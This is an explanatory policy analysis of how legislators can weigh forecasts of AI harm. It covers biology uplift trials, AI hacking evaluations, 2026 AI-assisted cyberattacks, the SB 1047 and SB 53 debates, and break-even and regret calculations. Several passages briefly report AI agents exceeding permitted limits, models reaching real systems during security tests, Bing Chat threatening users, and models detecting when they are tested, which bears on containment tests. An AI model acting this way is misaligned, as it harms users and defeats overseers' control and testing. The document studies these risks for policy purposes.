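Forecasters and their funders also have interests. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing the most in AI often give the earliest dates, so their spending and forecasts can reinforce each other without either being independent evidence. A company may also invest because it fears that a competitor will get there first, whatever it believes about the date. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned both the 2019 Metaculus forecasts and Cotra's 2020 report, funds work on risks from advanced AI. These interests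 don't make the forecasts wrong, and a company that opposes regulation has as much reason to promote late dates.

Conflicts of interest can affect the measurements too. OpenAI paid to develop FrontierMath, a benchmark used in several of the forecasts above, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score, according to Sarma and colleagues. An analyst should find out who paid for a test and who could see the answers.

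Published forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled at regular intervals became a schedule that the industry planned around, because firms expected to lose to their rivals if they fell behind it. Similarly, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and talent that make it arrive sooner, while a forecast of a late arrival can discourage investment or make governments complacent.

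A forecast made for a legislature may delay the event it predicts. If lawmakers believe the warning and slow development down, the event may not happen by the forecast date, and a grader who looks only at the date will count the forecast as wrong. The AI Futures Project partly avoids this problem by forecasting what would happen without a deliberate slowdown, but if a slowdown occurs, its forecast can't be graded. To stay accountable, a forecaster can give two dates, one with the proposed law and one without it, and add several short-term predictions that the law is unlikely to affect.

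## Getting from a predicted capability to a predicted harm

Most questions in forecasting tournaments and surveys are about what AI systems will be able to do. A law against catastrophe is meant to prevent harm to people, so legislators also need a forecast of how likely those capabilities are to cause deaths or large losses. Forecasters have much less data on harm than on capabilities. Evaluators can test a model thousands of times, but no known AI incident has been large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53.

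### The chain and its arithmetic

An analyst can divide the second forecast into four links:

1. **Capability:** an AI system has the dangerous ability.
2. **Access:** someone who wants to do harm can use the system, or the system acts harmfully by itself.
3. **Attempt:** that person or system tries to cause the harm.
4. **Failed defenses:** the attempt gets past everything that could stop it, including security measures, detection and the plain difficulty of the work.

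The chance of harm is the product of the four probabilities, provided that each one assumes the earlier links hold. Here is an invented example for one kind of attack in one year:

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0004

The capability is 80% likely to exist, but the chance of harm is only 1 in 2,500. Forecasters put most of their effort into estimating that 80%, although raising it can increase the risk the least. If the capability were certain, the risk would rise to 1 in 2,000. Tripling any one of the other three numbers would raise it to about 1 in 830.

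Those three numbers are mostly guesses. If each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27 either way, a range from about 1 in 93 to 1 in 67,500. The extremes require all three numbers to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and a factor of three marks the edge of a 90% range for each number, the 90% range for the result is roughly 1 in 370 to 1 in 17,000. But the errors are probably linked. If a model makes an attack easier, people who would otherwise have thought it hopeless may try it, so the chance of an attempt may rise along with the chance of success.

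The example suits attacks that few people attempt. Hackers try constantly, so an analyst forecasting harm from cyberattacks should count attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals make 10,000 AI-run attempts a year to hack power and water companies, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a billion-dollar loss. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 18%. If cheaper tools double the number of attempts, the chance rises to 33%, even though the models are no more capable.

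An analyst also has to subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. If AI makes an attacker 1.4 times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else, it accounts for less than a third of the resulting risk.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The biological attack that legislators hear about most involves a beginner who makes a dangerous virus with a language model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners with such laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that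 together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Graders did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, which is not a significant difference. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but chance could plausibly explain that gap too. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

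This result is good evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 steps. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, so they overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them.

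Participants had advantages that an attacker would lack. They had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials secretly, and used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. But the trial may also understate the danger, because beginners often cannot tell when a model is wrong, whereas a trained biologist can discard the bad advice and use the rest. The models are also well over a year old. At METR's middle doubling time of 131 days, time horizons would have grown about 12-fold since the trial ended, though nobody has shown that models improve as fast at helping with laboratory work as they do at programming.

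Developers have been more worried. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to beginners developing biological weapons. OpenAI raised its danger rating for such weapons. These decisions are compatible with the trial, which could not rule out meaningful help either. A company can reasonably add a filter on weaker evidence than a scientist needs to report an effect. But a committee should not treat a failure to rule out meaningful help as a finding that the model can provide it.

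### Hacking ability after Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first. In the chain from capability to harm, Anthropic was saying that the capability existed and was trying to restrict access.

A hacker needs to find a weakness in software and then build an exploit, a way to use that weakness to do something unauthorized. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, assessed the two skills separately. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Skeptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5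 matched Mythos on several tests and had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organizations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free model use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. A better comparison comes from curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models had been very good too. Its practical advantage may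 be in judging which flaws are serious, which saves time for both defenders and attackers.

Benchmarks of this kind provide little evidence about whether defenses would hold. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests that on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April, Mythos became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company. However, Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

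Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke through a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in, and did so in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only months earlier, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate on that network were below about 78%, 12 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so an attacker with $50,000 could afford hundreds of attempts.

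AISI had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, though, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test shows that a fairly secure network can be compromised when nobody responds to the attack. A bank with security staff on duty around the clock might catch the intruder.

### Which harms had become real by late 2026

When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, the bill's opponents could fairly call AI-run cyberattacks speculative, but that description no longer fits. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI,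 according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

Other governments described similar attacks. Switzerland confirmed its first five cases in which attackers used AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded, including two of the three against operators of critical infrastructure. Italy's response team saw agents break into many systems within hours. India's response team warned of AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorized payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

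These attacks still fall far short of what the state laws call catastrophic. The Swiss operators reported no major disruption, and the British cases mostly involved websites going down or attackers gaining a foothold. People who want rules only for demonstrated harms can also point out that the NCSC found no new kinds of weakness in the attacks it studied. Attackers used leaked passwords and exploited systems that were badly configured or required no login, and their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The agency believes ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of this activity.

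Four successes in five attempts is also a poor estimate of how often defenses fail, because the Swiss victims came forward voluntarily and a company that blocks an attack may never notice that an AI agent was behind it. Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the agency's first notice, adds that the number of such agents available online has almost doubled since October. This shows wider access to the tools, but not how many people use them.

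Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes hackers becoming "AI agent babysitters" while models attack websites by themselves. SB 53 covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and lawyers could disagree about whether these hackers provide it.

There is less evidence of the other feared harms. No known biological attack has depended on a language model. AI agents have exceeded their permitted limits, and in the summer of 2026 models from four leading companies reached real systems during security tests, but none of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. If one legislator says the harms discussed in 2024 were speculative and another says they have arrived, the two may therefore be thinking of different harms, or of the same harm at different scales.

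### The argument that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the best-known reasons to expect a long gap between capability and effect. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. It also distinguishes three stages, in which researchers develop a new method (invention), companies build products with it (innovation), and people and institutions change how they work (diffusion). In slides on the same argument, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the innovation, and diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps.

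Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. A hospital or a power company has to test a new system, satisfy regulators, train staff and decide who is liable if it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the most consequential uses to come decades after the capability. They also argue that good scores on exams and benchmarks are weak evidence that a product will be useful, because a benchmark measures progress in methods.

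The essay argues that protection against misuse should come mainly from existing defenses downstream of the model. A model that helps write an email usually lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but spam filters and browser warnings can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. Similarly, better tools for finding software flaws help the companies that fix them. The Swiss cyber chief took much the same view after the November attacks, saying that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*.

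Misuse, however, does not require wide adoption. A group could use a model to attack a water company even if no hospital or bank had adopted AI. Criminals do not wait for regulatory approval or worry about liability, and they can tolerate a tool that fails nine times in ten. An accident during a developer's own testing could also happen before the model has any customers. Slow adoption does protect against accidents in which an AI system makes a mistake while operating dangerous equipment, because somebody first has to put the system in charge of that equipment.

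Slow adoption can even make misuse worse, because defenders are among the slow adopters. An official at Britain's NCSC argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, and that automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. The Swiss agency wants companies to install critical security updates within 24 hours, but a large company may need weeks to check that an update doesn't break anything. Meanwhile, an AI agent can immediately start searching for systems without the update.

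*AI as Normal Technology* is strongest in predicting that effects will lag behind benchmarks. The beginners in the laboratory trial got little practical benefit from models that beat experts on written biology tests, and attackers in Britain succeeded mostly against organizations that had neglected basic precautions. The paper is weaker in predicting how long the lag will last. For hacking, seven months passed between the announcement of Mythos and the British warning, and many of the attackers were using cheap open models rather than the best ones. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but objects that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that the paper's argument does not extend to laws about harms that already exist. Those harms now include AI-run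 hacking but not AI-assisted bioterrorism.

### The least certain link for each harm

Sarma and colleagues recommend judging a new capability by whether it changes the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, or weakens existing safeguards in biology. That requires evidence about different links for different harms:

| Harm | Link with the weakest evidence | What would strengthen it |
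|---|---|---|
| Biological attack by a beginner | Whether AI help gets the person through the laboratory work | A larger trial with current models |
| Biological attack by trained people | Whether anyone with the skills makes an attempt | Police and intelligence records of past plots |
| Catastrophic cyberattack | Whether a break-in leads to massive damage | Tests against live defenders, and reports of losses and recovery times |
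| AI system escaping control | Whether a system would attempt large-scale harm in ordinary use | Incident rates across all use, and tests of containment |
| Accident with dangerous equipment | Whether operators put AI in charge of it | A register of AI systems that control critical equipment |

The main problem for the biological trial is the number of participants it would need. If 6.6% of beginners finish without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with AI, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They could reduce that number by recruiting people with some training, more of whom would finish. Biology graduates would also be more like the attackers who worry many specialists. To measure the effect of safeguards, researchers could give a third group the same models with their normal filters turned on.

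A trial cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack, and there are only a handful of historical cases. In the early 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. Its biological attacks failed, but it later killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway. The case shows that a group with resources may attempt an attack, and that it can fail because of practical problems a good adviser might have solved. One sect in several decades is too little evidence to tell whether the yearly chance of such an attempt is 1% or 5%, and that difference alone would change the predicted harm fivefold.

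For cyberattacks, the capability, access and attempts are now well documented. NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. It is still unclear what happens after they get in. AISI could repeat its hardest test with a professional team defending the network and record how often the team notices the attack, how long it takes to respond and whether the attacker still reaches the critical systems. Governments could ask companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. If AI agents made 5,000 attempts in a year and four succeeded, but only those four and one failure were known, defenses would look much less effective than they were.

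For loss of control, a count of incidents means little without knowing how much the models were used. Ten incidents in a thousand hours of use would be alarming, while ten in a billion might be rare faults, depending on how serious they were. SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents of deception but not how many hours their agents ran, so the reports alone will not be enough to calculate a rate. A test can show whether containment stops a model that tries to escape. It is much harder to show that a model that behaved well in the test would also do so when it had a real opportunity to misbehave, especially now that models can often tell when they are being tested.

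## Deciding whether to legislate on an uncertain forecast

Legislators have to vote on AI bills even though careful estimates of the harm from AI can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. California's SB 1047, the stricter bill that came before SB 53, is a useful example because its supporters and opponents argued openly about whether to act on a forecast.

### What SB 1047 required

The bill aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The June 2024 version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It named four kinds of "critical harm":

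- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that autonomously does something that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. The bill also required incident reports within 72 hours and, from 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor. Penalties could reach 10% of the model's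 development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. On a $500 million training run, the maximum penalties would be $50 million and $150 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

An earlier version of SB 1047 relied even more on forecasting. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), developers would have had to determine, before training, whether they could rule out a "hazardous capability", and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. Scaling laws can predict a model's loss before training but not its dangerous abilities, so few companies could have certified this honestly. The June version dropped that determination. Later amendments replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a weaker duty to take "reasonable care". Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the amendments also put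 a nine-member Board of Frontier Models in charge of oversight.

### The case for the bill and the case against it

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said that society had a history of "waiting for harms to happen, and then wringing our hands", according to Engadget. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, backed the bill. The Assembly committee argued that the bill's duties were not onerous, because they applied only to very expensive models and mostly matched what leading developers said they already did. It also quoted a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight." On this view, a law would place little burden on a careful company and would stop a careless one from dropping its promises when they became inconvenient.

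*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists OpenAI among the bill's opponents. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They objected to the bill's emphasis on hypothetical risks and worried about American competitiveness. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as the global center of the industry.

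Open models raised a separate problem, because a company that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back or supervise how people use them. Under the June text, a copy that someone else had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations still counted as a derivative of the original, so the company would have had to judge before release what other people might turn its model into. The committee replied that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled. That addressed the fear that downloaded models would have to include a kill switch, but a cautious company might still have decided not to publish its weights.

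### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose its targets. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was operating in a high-risk setting, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

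Newsom's third objection was that California should not settle for a solution that was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He also rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in addressing national security risks, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress failed to act.

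A trajectory analysis is itself a forecast, so in his veto Newsom was asking for a better forecast and a better-targeted bill, not arguing for waiting until people were hurt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the working group he convened, counted prediction and modeling as evidence, along with observed harm.

Many attackers in the 2026 wave of AI-assisted hacking used cheap open models, which gives Newsom's first objection some support. But the most capable models were still the first to break into well-defended test networks, so there is reason to watch the largest developers closely.

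### Which disputes were about the forecast

Only some of these disagreements would disappear if everybody accepted the same forecast:

| Dispute | Question in the SB 1047 debate | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Will models soon be able to help cause mass casualties? | Capability tests, trials with users, incident records |
| Cost | Would the duties drive research out of California? | Compliance spending, and where companies invest |
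| Open models | Should a company answer for versions that other people make? | Evidence on misuse and benefits, and a judgment about fairness |
| Regulator | Should a state or Congress decide? | A legal and political judgment |

A committee can test whether a disagreement is about the forecast by asking a witness to assume that the danger will arrive in two years. An opponent who would then support the bill disagrees about the forecast. One who would still oppose it, perhaps because only Congress should regulate national security, won't be persuaded by another chart of time horizons. The committee can also ask supporters to assume that progress stops tomorrow. If they would still want audits, their support doesn't depend on the danger arriving soon.

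### A break-even rule

A simple rule shows how the forecast and the cost fit together. A legislature should act now if:

p × r × L > C

Passing a law now breaks even when p × r × L = C, where p is the chance that the danger arrives before a later law could deal with it, r is the share of the loss that a law passed now would prevent, L is the loss, and C is the cost of acting now. Suppose the loss would be $500 billion, the law would prevent a tenth of it, and acting would cost $1 billion. The law then breaks even when p is 1 / (0.1 × 500), or 2%.

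The probability p should be the chance that the danger arrives before a later law could be in place, not the chance that it *ever* arrives. If the danger will not arrive until 2045, legislators can wait and write a better law. If it has a 1% chance of arriving in any year and a later law would take two years, p is about 2%.

Under the rule, SB 1047's supporters also needed to expect more than the bill's minimum harm of $500 million. A law that prevented a tenth of that loss would save $50 million, which could not justify a cost of $1 billion even if the loss were certain without the law. The case for such a law depends on much larger losses, repeated losses, or deaths that the dollar figure leaves out.

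No catastrophe occurred between the veto and January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, so the delay did no visible damage. This is only weak evidence that the risk was low, because even if the chance of a catastrophe in that period had been 10%, nothing would have happened nine times out of ten.

### When the chance is a guess

The rule looks precise, but the estimate of p may have little basis. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves the forecaster's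 own judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers."

In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more. If a legislature used the two medians as p in the example above, only the experts' median would justify the law.

A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably tell the two apart by their Brier scores, because the error changes the score so little on each question.

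This is a strong argument against basing a law on an estimate of extinction risk. It is weaker against forecasts of smaller, more common dangers, such as billion-dollar cyberattacks, because people can at least count attempts and losses. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replies that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately and complement scenario planning.

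A more difficult objection, from a reader's comment under the original essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, because a democratic government has to justify its restrictions to those who bear them. That is a reasonable principle of government, but following it doesn't reduce the risk.

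A guess can still be good enough for some decisions. Suppose informed people's estimates of p range from 0.4% to 3%. A measure worth adopting whenever p is above 0.2% is justified on every estimate, while one worth adopting only if p is above 50% is justified on none. Legislators have to decide whose estimate to believe only when a measure's threshold falls between 0.4% and 3%.

The share of the loss that a law prevents, r, is often as uncertain as p. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on whether companies' risk management works in practice, and considered it too early to tell how the new transparency laws would affect risk. If legislators debate only p, the bill's sponsor can assume a value of r that favors the bill.

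### When the loss has no limit, or the law does harm

If a loss is infinite, any chance of it above zero justifies any measure to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. Some people treat extinction as an infinite loss because it would prevent all future lives.

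The problem remains if we count only people alive today. At $10 million a life, the loss of eight billion people comes to $80 quadrillion. With r at 0.1, a law costing $1 trillion would break even at a chance of about 1 in 8,000, and nobody can tell such a chance from 1 in 80,000. If we treat the loss as unlimited, even a slight chance that a ban would move development to a more reckless country would also count as an infinite cost, and the rule would give no answer. A legislature does better to estimate the cost of a specific disaster, such as a month without power in several states, and consider extinction separately so that it doesn't decide every calculation.

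Laws can also do damage beyond their cost of compliance. The rule then becomes:

p × r × L > C + q × H

Here q is the chance that the law backfires and H is the harm if it does. With p at 5%, the law in the example would prevent an expected $2.5 billion of losses at a cost of $1 billion. But if there is also a 10% chance that the law delays defensive tools and so causes $20 billion of damage, its expected cost rises to $3 billion, more than the losses it would be expected to prevent.

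Sarma and colleagues list several ways this could happen. Compliance costs may favor large companies over startups, barriers to open models may concentrate power in a few laboratories, and rules may hamper defensive uses of AI. They note that such harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. A law could also give the public what Newsom called a "false sense of security" about the models it does not cover.

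In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recount that the American government tried to restrict encryption because officials feared criminals would use it to hide their communications. The government imposed export controls, proposed requiring that it be given access to encrypted communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Had the government succeeded, it would have made the public it meant to protect less secure.

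### Waiting for demonstrated harm

The case for regulating only demonstrated harms is stronger than its critics often allow. Once a harm has occurred, legislators can learn who was hurt, how, and which rule might have prevented it. Without that knowledge, they are likely to regulate the wrong thing. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Waiting is also fairer to people whom a restriction would burden even though they have done nothing wrong.

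Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, took a more moderate position during the SB 1047 debate. They argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, and that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds then in use. But they expected much riskier models in the near future and called for early-warning systems. They also proposed a blueprint matching conditions, such as a dangerous capability or a documented harm, to policy responses agreed in advance.

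Waiting to legislate works best when harms start small, are easy to see and can be reversed. With voice-cloning fraud, for example, a legislature can learn from the first thousand cases. Waiting works badly when the first clear case is a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time even if each flight had a 28% chance of failure, so the record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

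### Acting on plausible danger

Supporters of early action reply that requiring proof before legislating can prevent the proof from being produced. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that AI companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to collect or publish it. When Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write about dangers, because an opponent might use the documents in court. If no law requires records, the companies that record the least will look safest, and a legislature that waits for evidence may wait a long time.

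Casper and colleagues also cite past warnings that came true. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. Defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels spent decades asking for more research before governments acted. Casper and colleagues set a passage from Lofgren's letter beside similar statements about tobacco from 1965 and the climate from 1990, and challenge readers to tell which is which.

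The comparison gives reason to be wary of motives, but it doesn't show that the letter was wrong, because someone who opposed a needless law would also ask for evidence. Casper and colleagues similarly object that five of the seventeen people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had industry ties it did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't show whether committal laws need strong evidence.

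The precautionary argument is weakest when its supporters don't say how far restrictions should go. Sarma and colleagues observe that people can defend almost any safety measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan ask those who want to restrict AI to say in advance whether they would also require approval for every model or limit where researchers may travel. They fear that controls would keep tightening because competitors can match the leading models within months. Supporters of early action should therefore name the evidence that would make a restriction unnecessary and the evidence that would justify the next one.

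### Measures that help under any forecast

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce evidence. By February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 evidence-producing measures they recommend, and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

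California's SB 1047 contained both process rules and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. SB 53 dropped the ban and kept mostly process rules, which depend least on the forecast.

Applying the break-even rule to different measures shows why. The figures below are invented, and the loss is $500 billion throughout:

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Break-even p | What the forecast must establish |
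|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | $20 million | 1% | 0.4% | That serious incidents are possible |
| Disclosure of safety plans | $50 million | 2% | 0.5% | That developers face serious risks |
| Independent testing | $250 million | 5% | 1% | Which capabilities to test for |
| Safety duties like SB 1047's | $1 billion | 10% | 2% | Which harms are plausible soon |
| Temporary pause | $50 billion | 20% | 50% | That the danger is close, and that a pause would help |
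| Permanent ban | $200 billion | 50% | 80% | What to ban, and that its dangers outweigh its benefits |

Bans and pauses prevent the largest share of the loss here, but their cost rises faster than their benefit. This depends on the assumptions. If a pause cost only $5 billion, it would break even at a p of 5%. If it kept its original cost but prevented only 10% of the loss because developers abroad ignored it, it would need a p of 100% to break even. People who disagree about a pause may therefore learn more from arguing about its cost and about foreign cooperation than from continuing to argue about when superintelligence will arrive.

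A pause also depends on timing, unlike disclosure, since incident reports are useful whenever the incidents happen. A pause that ends two years before the danger arrives may achieve little unless people use the time well, and one that starts a month late achieves nothing.

Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience, which means strengthening society's defenses instead of restricting models. Governments could pay for security testing of hospitals, schools and power grids, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more strictly. These steps would also reduce harm from ordinary hackers and terrorists, so they have value even if p is zero. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the federal government has done little of this. They also describe transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as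 common ground between people who see AI as a normal technology and those who don't.

Cheap measures can let legislators avoid a hard decision. In the table, disclosure prevents only 2% of the loss. If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, a law that only requires reports may document the problem without preventing it. Reports help only if a government has staff who can understand them and the power to respond.

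### Planning with scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around one date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether it is plausible, whether it would matter and whether they are ready. A legislature can likewise look for an option that does tolerably well in each of several possible futures.

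Using the figures for testing and a pause from the table above, the total cost of each option, in billions of dollars, would be:

| Option | Danger arrives before a later law | Danger does not arrive in time | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 500 | 0 | 50 |
| Independent testing | 475.25 | 0.25 | 25.25 |
| Temporary pause | 450 | 50 | 50 |

Regret is the difference between an option's cost and the cost of the best option in the same future. Passing no law has a regret of $50 billion if the danger arrives early, because pausing development would have saved that much, and a pause has the same regret if the danger does not arrive. Testing has the smallest worst-case regret, and this comparison does not require an estimate of p.

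Choosing the scenarios still requires some judgment of probability. Adding a third column for an alien invasion, for example, would make planetary defenses look prudent. Calling a scenario "plausible" means judging that its chance is not negligible, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask what that judgment is based on. But people can agree that a danger is plausible more easily than they can agree on whether its chance is 1% or 3%.

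Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to say how a decision would change the outcome. Knowing that the chance of disaster is 20% is little help to legislators if the proposed law would leave it at 20%. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a $500 billion loss at 5% without a law and 4.5% with it. The law would then prevent an expected $2.5 billion of losses, and nobody would need to estimate r separately.

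Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security planning assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building the ability to test models too early. They apply this reasoning to testing and monitoring, where a false alarm does little harm, so it is not an argument for a ban.

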